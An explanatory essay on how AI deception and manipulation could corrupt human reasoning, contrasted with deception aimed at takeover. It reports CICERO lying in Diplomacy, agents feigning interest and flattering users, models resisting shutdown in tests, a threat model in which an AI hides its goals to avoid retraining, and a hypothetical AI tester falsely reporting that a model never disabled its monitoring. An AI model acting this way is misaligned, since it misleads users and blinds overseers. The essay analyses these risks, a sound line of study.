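# Could AI Deception Corrupt Human Reasoning, and How Does That Differ from Deception Aimed at Overpowering Humans?

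## What deception, manipulation and damage to judgement mean

Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing, power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these chatbots to look things up, get advice and talk through decisions. The conversations can leave people with worse beliefs, either because the information is false or because it is true but slanted. Researchers in AI safety and philosophy worry that AI could damage the way people reason, so that individuals and whole societies become worse at telling true from false. They also worry that an AI system could mislead the people in charge of it to bring about a takeover, gaining power that humans can no longer take back. Writers on both subjects use the words "deception" and "manipulation", but they do not always mean the same thing by them.

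### Two tests for deception

Philosophers usually define deceiving someone as intending them to believe something you know to be false. This definition is hard to apply to AI because it is unsettled whether language models have beliefs or intentions. *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines deception by behaviour, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system's behaviour must regularly tend to leave people with false beliefs, and must do so because the system is optimising for something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. A chatbot that occasionally invents a book title does not meet this definition, because the error is accidental. CICERO, which Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, does meet it. Meta meant CICERO to be largely honest, but Park and colleagues found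 in the game transcripts that it had agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there.

Suppose a bicycle shop puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks about an electric bicycle. The chatbot says that the bicycle won a design award, goes further on one charge than its rivals and has thousands of five-star reviews. All of that is true, but the answer leaves out that the brakes wear quickly and that a new battery costs half as much as the bicycle. One such answer is not enough to show deception under Park and colleagues' test. But if customers regularly come away believing that the bicycle has no serious drawbacks, and the chatbot answers this way because the shop set it up to sell, then it is deceiving them even though everything it says is true.

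In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) proposes a different test. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under those conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is, but she may still reason badly.

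To apply the test to the bicycle, suppose the customer starts out 50% confident that it is the right one for her, and the chatbot's answer raises that to 75%. If she would have been 40% confident after seeing every review and price list and taking an afternoon to think, the answer was deceptive, because it widened the gap from 10 points to 35. If full information would have brought her to 80%, the answer was not deceptive, because it narrowed the gap from 30 points to 5. If full information would have brought her to 60%, the answer was deceptive, because it pushed her in the right direction but so far that the gap grew from 10 points to 15. Tarsney's example is a car maker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won another from a more credible organisation. People put up with this from one another because they have learned to expect and discount it. Tarsney argues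 for a stricter rule for AI, which can produce such material in far greater quantity and perhaps with far greater skill.

The tests differ in who decides what counts as misleading. Park and colleagues need an outside judge to say that the resulting belief is false. Tarsney deliberately avoids this, because a standard based on what people ought to believe would allow an AI to hide evidence of vaccine side effects as long as people ended up justifiably believing that vaccines are generally safe. On Tarsney's test, hiding that evidence is deceptive if the full record would have left the listener less sure. Awkwardly, the test also counts a chatbot as deceiving someone if it talks her out of a conspiracy theory she would still believe after reading all the evidence. Tarsney estimates that checking even one model directly would take thousands of hours of human work.

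Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a second survey titled *AI Deception*, propose a narrower definition than either, adding that the listener must act on the belief in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system. To tell deception from hallucination (fabricated or unfaithful output), they look for three signs: the misleading output becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. An experimenter can check all three. However, their formal definition compares the listener's belief with the system's own "belief", a notion that behavioural definitions were meant to avoid.

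### Persuasion, manipulation and the selection of facts

Persuasion is the broad term for changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. In this scheme, deception is the kind of manipulation that works by instilling false beliefs. Playing on someone's emotions to get them to act can be manipulation even if it creates no false belief.

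The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on awareness. It describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas someone persuaded by honest argument authentically endorses the new belief. Tarsney doubts that manipulation must be hidden, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if nothing bad comes of it. Rational persuasion does not harm autonomy, but it can still end badly. For example, someone might take good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

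The distinction is clear enough in theory, but Jones and Bergen (2024) conclude in their research review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, that in many cases there may be no bright line, citing the selective use of facts as an example. Every answer has to select facts, since no chatbot could list everything known about a bicycle, and a good adviser leaves most of it out. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any conversation has to structure information, yet they list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. The shop's chatbot gives relevant and true facts, as rational persuasion requires. Whether it also manipulates depends on what it omitted and how much the omission would have mattered to this customer, and the transcript shows neither.

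Experimenters run into the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of moving participants towards one side of a question. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another they kept the hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The second condition forbade lies, but the model still concealed its aim, so it was hardly engaged in the transparent argument that Jones and Bergen mean by rational persuasion. Across 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative techniques in the model's text did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Researchers therefore have to assess a text's fairness and its effect on people separately, because each is a poor guide to the other.

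### When a false belief becomes epistemic corruption

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. A person's or society's epistemics are the ways they form, check, share and revise beliefs.

One independent review could correct a customer's false belief that the bicycle's brakes last well. Her situation is worse if, after a year of asking chatbots, she has stopped reading independent reviews and accepts any answer that sounds fluent. This worse habit of judgement will lead her to make mistakes about matters unrelated to bicycles. Another harm occurs if so many shoppers stop reading reviews that the reviewers give up, or if machine-written reviews crowd out the real ones, because even a careful customer then has nowhere to check. Public debate, journalism and science are shared processes of the same sort.

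Epistemic corruption means lasting damage to habits of judgement or to shared processes. A single false belief does not qualify, however harmful it is. The term comes from philosophy unrelated to AI. Kidd, in *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression*, applies it to a person's "epistemic character", meaning her dispositions to argue, evaluate and reflect in certain ways. Such damage usually builds up over many interactions. It can create a new intellectual vice, bring out a dormant one, or make an existing one stronger, wider in scope or harder to dislodge. Kidd also counts cases in which good qualities never develop. A pupil who never learns to check a source because she has always had a chatbot to ask would be an example.

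The philosopher Blake-Turner's work on fake news helps describe damage to shared processes. It uses the term "epistemic environment" for, roughly, all the resources and circumstances that affect whether people in a community can know things. Fake news degrades this environment by undermining confidence in institutions and changing people's habits. Blake-Turner adds that this is a problem even when the loss of confidence is rational. For example, someone who learns that many online reviews are fake is right to trust reviews less, but honest reviewers then lose readers too.

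*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for AI. The risks it lists for individuals include cognitive deskilling, the weakening of a person's own reasoning through reliance on AI. For societies, it describes the contamination of sources that everyone depends on, a "verification crisis" in which it becomes unclear how to settle competing claims, and a narrowing of thought as most people consult similar models. The paper presents these as risks to prepare for, and the evidence it cites on deskilling is still early. Several of the risks don't require deception, since people who rely on a chatbot that has always been accurate could still lose the ability to notice if it became inaccurate.

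### Where the deception comes from

The person using the AI may be the deceiver, as when a scammer has a language model write phishing emails.

A company may also steer its own chatbot, either in training or through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate a widely shared fear that companies could steer what millions of users believe. The paper points out that a company could do this less blatantly by having its chatbot stress some sources or arguments over others.

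The third source is behaviour that the model learned without anyone asking for it. Park and colleagues describe a system that Meta researchers trained to negotiate with people over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it did not value so that it could later present giving them up as a concession. Models also learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes a model's answers less accurate. Jones and Bergen trace deceptive output to examples in the text a model learned from, to rewards in its post-training (later training that shapes its behaviour), or to instructions in the conversation itself.

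Researchers often use two categories, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that people intentionally use AI to cause harm, and misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Company steering fits neither very well, because the user means no harm and the model is doing what its developer wants. Yet all three can produce the same words. The slanted answer about the bicycle could come from a private seller who asked a chatbot for a flattering advert, a shop that told its chatbot to keep quiet about the brakes, or a shop that trained its chatbot by rewarding sales, without ever mentioning brakes. The remedies differ, however. Tarsney suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of its prompt, which would expose the seller and the first shop but would not show what the second shop's training had rewarded.

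### How studies measure a change of belief

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them talk to a chatbot and then ask again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. They defined the effect as the difference in average final opinion between people the chatbot had tried to persuade and a control group who had no persuasive conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also describes asking the same questions before and after the conversation. Knowing where each person started lets researchers detect smaller shifts.

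Suppose 200 people rate a plan for more nuclear power stations. A random half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the plan, while the control half chat about something else. Both halves begin at an average of 50. Afterwards the persuaded half averages 62 and the control half averages 53. The control half rose 3 points without any persuasion, so the effect is 62 − 53 = 9 percentage points, rather than the full 12-point rise.

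Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average of persuaded group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation in the nuclear example is 30 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools studies using this measure, d, with a small correction for sample size. The corrected statistic is called Hedges' g.

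The choice of unit can make an effect look large or small. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly, in one conversation, against each participant's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. When the researchers treated one item, a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. "Percentage points" can thus mean an average shift along a scale or a change in the share of people on one side. The second figure can be much larger, because a modest shift can move many people near the middle to the other side.

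The studies also used different control groups. Velez and colleagues had theirs chat about impressions of autumn. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards slanted towards one side, so their results measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. People could have changed their minds even if the measured effect were zero.

Stated opinions also do not always predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A belief scale also does not show how a person reached her answer. Two people whose beliefs shift by nine points look identical in the data, even if one saw good evidence and the other saw a slanted selection. To find out whether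 either now reasons worse, researchers have to test how she judges new claims without the AI's help.

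## How AI could damage human reasoning: the theoretical argument

One misleading answer from a chatbot is unlikely to damage anybody's ability to reason. The worry is about people who form a large share of their beliefs with AI's help, year after year. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, name three ways in which this could make whole societies worse at reasoning: persuasion and manipulation, "cognitive offloading" (leaving mental work to a machine), and feedback loops between people and AI systems. Other writers divide the subject differently, but most rely on some version of this argument:

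1. People get more and more of their information, and of their help in weighing it, from AI systems.
2. Something other than the truth partly determines what these systems tell people, such as users' approval or the aims of whoever runs the system.
3. People's usual defences, such as judging arguments on their merits, remembering who has been right and comparing sources, often fail to reveal this.
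4. The effects last, because people lose the habit of checking and because the sources they would check against change too.
5. Therefore, AI could leave individuals and societies worse at forming and checking beliefs.

The argument does not require an AI system to have hostile aims, and most of what the system tells people could be true. Critics mainly dispute that people's defences are as weak as the argument assumes and that the effects last. In reply, writers have proposed five main ways AI could damage reasoning: selected evidence, training on human approval, the unreliability of human values in unfamiliar situations, justified trust, and feedback through society.

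### Selected evidence

A persuader can change a perfectly rational person's decisions without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and the model assumes that she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

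With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is below 50%. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can do better than either by choosing a test that flags all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. This test flags 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. The judge uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

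P(guilty | flagged) = (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

She therefore convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor picked the test to get as many convictions as possible. She gets 70 of the 100 cases right, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody, so she gained nothing from the investigation. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would have under full disclosure.

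The prosecutor can win only so many convictions, because a rational judge's belief after the test, averaged over all defendants, must equal her belief before it. Here, she ends up 50% sure of guilt for 60% of defendants and certain of innocence for the other 40%, which averages out at 30%. The share of convictions therefore cannot exceed 30% divided by the level of certainty she demands, so a high standard of proof protects people against selected evidence. If she demanded 90% certainty, the prosecutor could win at most 33 convictions in 100.

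Chatbot users are in a weaker position than the judge. A company can decide how its chatbot selects facts in millions of conversations, and users rarely know what it decided. If the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's test was perfect, the prosecutor could use one that flagged everybody and win 100 convictions. Also, nothing forces a chatbot to report honestly, and real people depart from Bayes' rule. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models distort factual material, reviews older psychological research in which the order of arguments, the precision of numbers and the choice between equivalent descriptions affected people's judgements.

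The economist Tadepalli asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022) whether the prosecutor model was useful for thinking about AI. One reply was that developers, unlike judges, choose what the persuader wants, so they could heavily penalise an AI for withholding information. On this view, the harder problem is getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes the prosecutor does. This is a good reply if the developer wants users to be well informed, but it is less reassuring if the developer wants the evidence slanted.

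The judge could also improve her position by moving first. If she announced that she would convict only on conclusive evidence, the prosecutor's best response would be to run a perfect test, since 30 convictions are better than none. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the persuader's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, and supports this with simulations in which language models played such games. A single chatbot user cannot set terms this way, but a regulator or a large customer might.

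Rival chatbots might also expose one another's omissions. In theory, competition among persuaders can either increase or reduce the information they reveal (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017, *Competition in Persuasion*). In a laboratory experiment with human participants, adding a second persuader brought out more information, though still much less than the two could have revealed (Wu and Ye, 2021, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*).

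It is unclear how often AI persuaders work mainly by choosing which facts to present. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model instructed to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found more outright falsehood, with AI persuaders making false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. They used misleading truths without any falsehoods in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, though that may be an undercount because misleading statements are harder to identify than false ones.

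The prosecutor's judge never reasons badly, and her beliefs are right on average, so selected evidence alone leads to worse decisions but not to epistemic corruption. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) goes further and argues that most persuasion works by giving people true reasons to do what is in their interests. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who gained power in the US Senate by learning what each senator wanted and arranging trades, including swaps of committee seats, that left everyone involved better off. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals.

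Binder still thinks this is dangerous because, although each person gains from her own deal, the deals together could give the AI more power than anybody wanted it to have. Nobody becomes worse at reasoning in this scenario, so the scenario matters more for the risk of takeover than for epistemic corruption.

### Training on human approval

A chatbot's answers might not track the truth because a company deliberately slants them, but the usual method of post-training could also cause this without anyone intending it. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the second model. No stage of this process measures truth directly, and raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can recognise it.

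Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Raters approve of 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, because they do not notice the errors. Its approval rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. If the chatbot learns to get ten more questions right, the rate rises to 82%. If instead its wrong answers become as convincing as its right ones, the rate rises to 90%, although the chatbot is no more accurate. Training strengthens whatever raises the approval rate, so in this example it rewards convincing errors three times as much as it rewards the extra knowledge. The danger is smaller where raters can check an answer, for instance by running code, because an error is then hard to disguise.

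In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained one language model to shift another's position on debatable claims. They rewarded the persuader according to how much further the listener moved in the desired direction than it would have by default. Training made even a small model much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against. But the listeners were all language models, and the 45 human participants only judged whether the listeners' changes of position were reasonable, so the study does not show that such training would make a model more persuasive to humans.

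The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier would expect humans to resist AI deception. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than is widely believed. They check whether a message fits what they already believe and has good arguments behind it, and whether the speaker is well informed, has their interests at heart and will have to answer for mistakes. Introducing an interview with Mercier, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarised his conclusion as being that mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence.

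*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts that Mercier is right about conversations between humans but denies that the same holds for AI. People who speak fluently and confidently damage their reputations if they keep turning out to be wrong, so fluency and confidence are reasonable, if imperfect, signs that a speaker knows the subject. Training can give an AI the same fluency and confidence without the knowledge or the reputational risk that accompanies them in people. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them traits that bypass the checks humans evolved to apply to information.

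This is only a partial answer to Mercier. It explains why people might misjudge the source, but they can still ask whether a claim fits what they already know. Companies also have reputations to lose, and someone who uses the same chatbot every day has many chances to notice when it is wrong. The answer is most convincing for questions like whether a new tax will help the economy, where the user knows little and mistakes take years to come to light, if they ever do.

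### Human values in unfamiliar situations

Machine-learning systems often do well on the kinds of input they were trained on and badly on others. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier misidentify a photograph with changes too small for a human to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Wei Dai's 2018 AI Alignment Forum post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* argues that human values probably have a similar weakness.

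The first problem Dai describes is that even an "aligned" AI, one that sincerely tries to do what people want, could corrupt their values by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures harder to resist than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what someone would like most is in effect searching for whatever produces the strongest response in her, and it may find something that she can't resist but would not value on reflection. Similarly, if she asks for help with a moral question and the AI looks for the reasoning she will find most convincing, it may produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

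Dai's other problem is deliberate corruption. People and AI systems will have an incentive to change others' values for their own benefit, and Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's favour, so an AI can learn to manipulate people relatively easily. A defensive AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a comparable measure for that. The target could cut off all outside contact, but she would then lose the conversations through which her moral views might improve. Dai adds that only someone who is certain of a few simple values can just tell her AI to block any message that might change her mind.

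Some researchers who replied to the post thought the comparison with machine learning was too strong, because humans can stop and reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning should help them notice when an intuition has gone wrong, and it has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai responded that intuition and explicit reasoning can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that human persuaders can already exploit this.

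Another reply raised the question of what it would mean for someone's values to be wrong. A classifier can be wrong about a photograph because there is a fact about what the photograph shows, but it is not obvious that any such fact could make a person's values wrong. Dai responded that values make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that a person's reactions outside that range are closer to random, so nobody should treat them as what she really wants. Tarsney's test avoids this difficulty for beliefs because it is based on what someone would think after seeing the evidence and taking time to reflect. A similar test for values would be less reliable, because an AI could influence the reflection itself.

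Dai's argument is an analogy, and it doesn't establish how strange a situation would have to be before human judgement broke down. It might take a world transformed by technology, in which case the problem is distant. But if a thorough enough search for persuasive arguments is enough, the problem could arise in ordinary conversations with a capable chatbot.

### Good reasons to stop checking

Even sensible people in ordinary situations can have good reason to stop checking what an AI tells them. Suppose checking an answer takes 20 minutes and always catches an error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes ten hours on average. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking saves an average of 60 minutes per answer, which is worth the 20 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, checking saves only 6 minutes, so a sensible person stops doing it. As chatbots improve, people therefore have less reason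 to check them. But people who have stopped checking will be slow to notice if the error rate rises again. And even when the overall error rate is low, somebody may have steered the answers on a few subjects.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online forum post, gives a hypothetical example. A politician has an AI adviser that has often surprised him by being right. He once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him, falsely, that a human adviser he has worked with for years is secretly undermining him. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI produced or promoted much of this material. When he asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments it can find. He has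 no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the earlier surprising ones that proved true.

The post also argues against relying on people to learn to distrust such systems, because officials who distrusted a very capable AI would work more slowly than those who trusted it and would tend to lose out to them. However, the post deliberately assumes a worst case in which an AI is trying to mislead people, other AI systems may collude with it, and there are no protective measures. It accepts that a rival AI could expose the lie if it had the motive and the opportunity.

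One objection is that the politician is deferring to the AI rather than being persuaded by it. The philosopher McKenna, in the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, gives the example of someone who hears that a favourite political commentator thinks higher taxes would harm the economy, and comes to think so too. The commentator has influenced this person but, in McKenna's view, has not persuaded her, because she has not considered any arguments. The politician is in as much danger either way, but the distinction affects how researchers should look for that danger. An experiment in which people talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for ten minutes mostly measures how persuasive its arguments are, and cannot measure the trust that builds up over a year of good advice.

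McKenna also doubts that listening to AI makes people less rational. Someone who changes her mind after thinking over a chatbot's good arguments has responded to reasons as she should. She often has to trust the chatbot for facts she cannot check, but she has to trust human sources in the same way, and they also lie and make mistakes. A very well-informed and trustworthy friend might be a better guide than a chatbot, but few people have such a friend for every subject, and a chatbot's summary is better than an ill-informed friend's opinion. This defence covers only cases in which the chatbot offers genuine reasons, because McKenna sets bad actors aside. It also starts from evidence that AI is about as persuasive as humans, but the studies McKenna cites used models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which much more capable models have since replaced.

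McKenna has more sympathy for a worry from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that a person who cannot give the arguments on both sides of a question does not really understand her own view, even if it is correct. One person can safely leave that understanding to others, but if everybody relied on AI summaries, nobody might have it. McKenna is unsure about this worry because it is hard to explain step by step why people would stop examining evidence for themselves. The falling value of checking partly explains it. Each person has good reason to skip each check and does not consider the small loss to everyone else when one fewer person knows the evidence.

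*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which people judge an answer by its plausibility instead of evaluating it. They accept or reject a finished answer without comparing it with evidence, hearing objections or revising their view. The paper attributes this to the design of language models, which it says have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. That claim is open to dispute, but the argument about people does not depend on it, because a person could lose the habit of evaluating answers by relying on any source that was nearly always right.

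### Feedback through society

A person who stops checking claims can still benefit from other people's checking. This protection weakens if everybody relies on the same AI systems and those systems learn from what everybody writes. Marchal and colleagues describe a loop in which one AI system reports a piece of news and other AI systems absorb the report and spread it further. Even a reader who carefully compares three sources may then find only repetitions of the same original report.

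*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, 100 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly makes her own measurements, which are right on average but imprecise. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes hers, so she counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

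The outcome depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If there are N participants including the AI, each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence that people fed into it by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

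With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, this product is 0.81. The repeated evidence fades, and the group gets closer to the truth as it makes more measurements. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the repeated evidence counts for more each round. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon make almost no difference. The group becomes increasingly certain of an answer that depends on chance errors in its earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that whenever the product is above 1, the group's estimate will not settle on the truth.

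The proof does not show how far from the truth the group ends up, and the error could be small. The people in the model also never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own views back to them. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual's view less weight as a group gets larger, so a population of millions would not automatically cross the threshold. Fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people, would also work against lock-in.

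In a simulation, the researchers had the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was really the same model summarising their own opinions. On every topic, they converged near one end of the opinion scale. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began divided, but after 200 rounds almost all of them were close to one extreme. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, which made convergence more likely than it would be in real life.

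Qiu and colleagues also looked for narrowing in real use, analysing 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. At each of three model updates, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards. Over the whole year, though, that variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers tracked the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary because something else may have changed at the same times.

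AI forgeries could also weaken people's trust in genuine evidence. Suppose one official in ten takes bribes. Recordings that seem to show bribery surface for about half of the corrupt officials and, because forgery is difficult, only about 1% of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees such a recording should be about 85% confident that the official is corrupt. Now suppose AI makes forgery so easy that these recordings surface for about 25% of honest officials. The same viewer should be only about 18% confident. The genuine recordings are still accurate, but viewers who can't tell them from forgeries learn little from them, and a corrupt official can dismiss them as fakes.

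*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that many people in this position will fall into "epistemic learned helplessness", giving up on looking for the truth because checking has become too hard. Trust in fact-checkers and other safeguards would also fall when people needed them most. The prediction assumes that methods of checking will not keep up with AI-generated content. In the example, a reliable way to authenticate recordings would let people easily dismiss forgeries and rely on genuine recordings again.

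### Could AI improve reasoning instead?

The same mechanisms could work in people's favour. If the prosecutor had to run a perfect test, the judge would get all 100 cases right instead of 70. Yang and colleagues think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they do not expect this to happen by default. Experiments in which chatbots talked people out of false beliefs partly support the hopeful view. Even Dai, who worries about the corruption of human values, has suggested that AI could help people reflect on moral and philosophical questions.

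McKenna is mainly concerned with who would control such help. Good arguments exist on several sides of most questions, and people depend on one another to come up with them. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and those models can produce far more arguments than human writers can. The companies could therefore decide which arguments most people see, even if they meant well and every argument was sound. If one company were sincerely mistaken about something, its chatbot could give millions of people good arguments for the same mistaken view.

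## How this differs from deception aimed at overpowering humans

All five of these mechanisms could make people reason worse without any AI system trying to gain power over them. Writers who fear a takeover have a different kind of deception in mind, in which a misaligned AI hides its aims until humans cannot stop it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and are very good at achieving them.
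2. Training is imprecise, so some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to seek it.
4. Developers who discovered the goal would retrain the system or shut it down, so it also has a reason to behave well and conceal the goal while they can still do so.
5. Once it has enough power to resist them, it no longer needs to pretend.

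Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, lists some common reasons to doubt that AI will overpower humans. An AI would have to seek power strongly enough to risk the attempt and be capable enough to succeed. People might avoid building such a system, or might use other AI tools to resist it. But some recent models have schemed and deceived people in tests to achieve their goals, as Axios noted in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

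### A false report and a slanted answer

Suppose an AI company gives the same model two jobs. As a tester, the model checks the company's next model for dangerous behaviour and reports to the engineer who decides whether to release it. The next model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 12 of 500 trials, but the tester reports that this never happened. The tester lies because it has a hidden goal that the next model shares and would be better able to achieve.

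As a public chatbot, the model answers a million people's questions about a proposed law that would require AI companies to accept outside inspections. Every fact it gives is true, but it describes the costs of inspections at length and barely mentions the accidents they might prevent.

| | False test report | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI need its own goal? | Yes | No |
| Who has to believe it? | One engineer | Some fraction of a large public |
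| What counts as success? | Release of the next model, and eventually control | A shift in opinion, if anyone wanted one |
| Is there a decisive moment? | Yes, when humans can no longer intervene | Usually not |
| How could people notice? | By repeating the test | By comparing many answers |
| Can people undo the harm? | Only before the takeover | Often, but slowly |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Plan for months and evade oversight | Write fluently for a large audience |
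| What helps? | Independent tests and limits on the AI | Outside audits and rival sources |

The report is part of a takeover attempt only because the model has a goal of its own. If the model had misread a log, the report would be a mistake. If training had taught the model that engineers like clean results, the report would still be deceptive under Park and colleagues' behavioural test and could still lead to the release of a dangerous model, but the model that wrote it would not be seeking power. A model could give the slanted answer without a hidden goal. The company may have asked for it, or users who dislike regulation may have rewarded similar answers during training. As Dai argued, even an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt people's values by accident.

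The engineer is hard to deceive because she knows the subject, can read the logs and is expected to be suspicious, but she is the only person the model has to convince. The chatbot has to reach many more people, though it can fail to persuade almost all of them. Suppose its million users are also the only voters in a referendum on the inspection law, which would have passed by 520,000 votes to 480,000. If the slanted answer switches 3% of the voters from support to opposition, the law fails by 490,000 to 510,000, even though the other 97% vote as they would have anyway.

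The engineer's decision determines whether the false report worked. A takeover might require many such deceptions, but at some point humans lose the ability to reverse it, whether or not they realise this. Voters lose a law on the day of the referendum, but their judgement stays as it was. Epistemic corruption doesn't happen on a particular day, and perhaps nobody wanted it.

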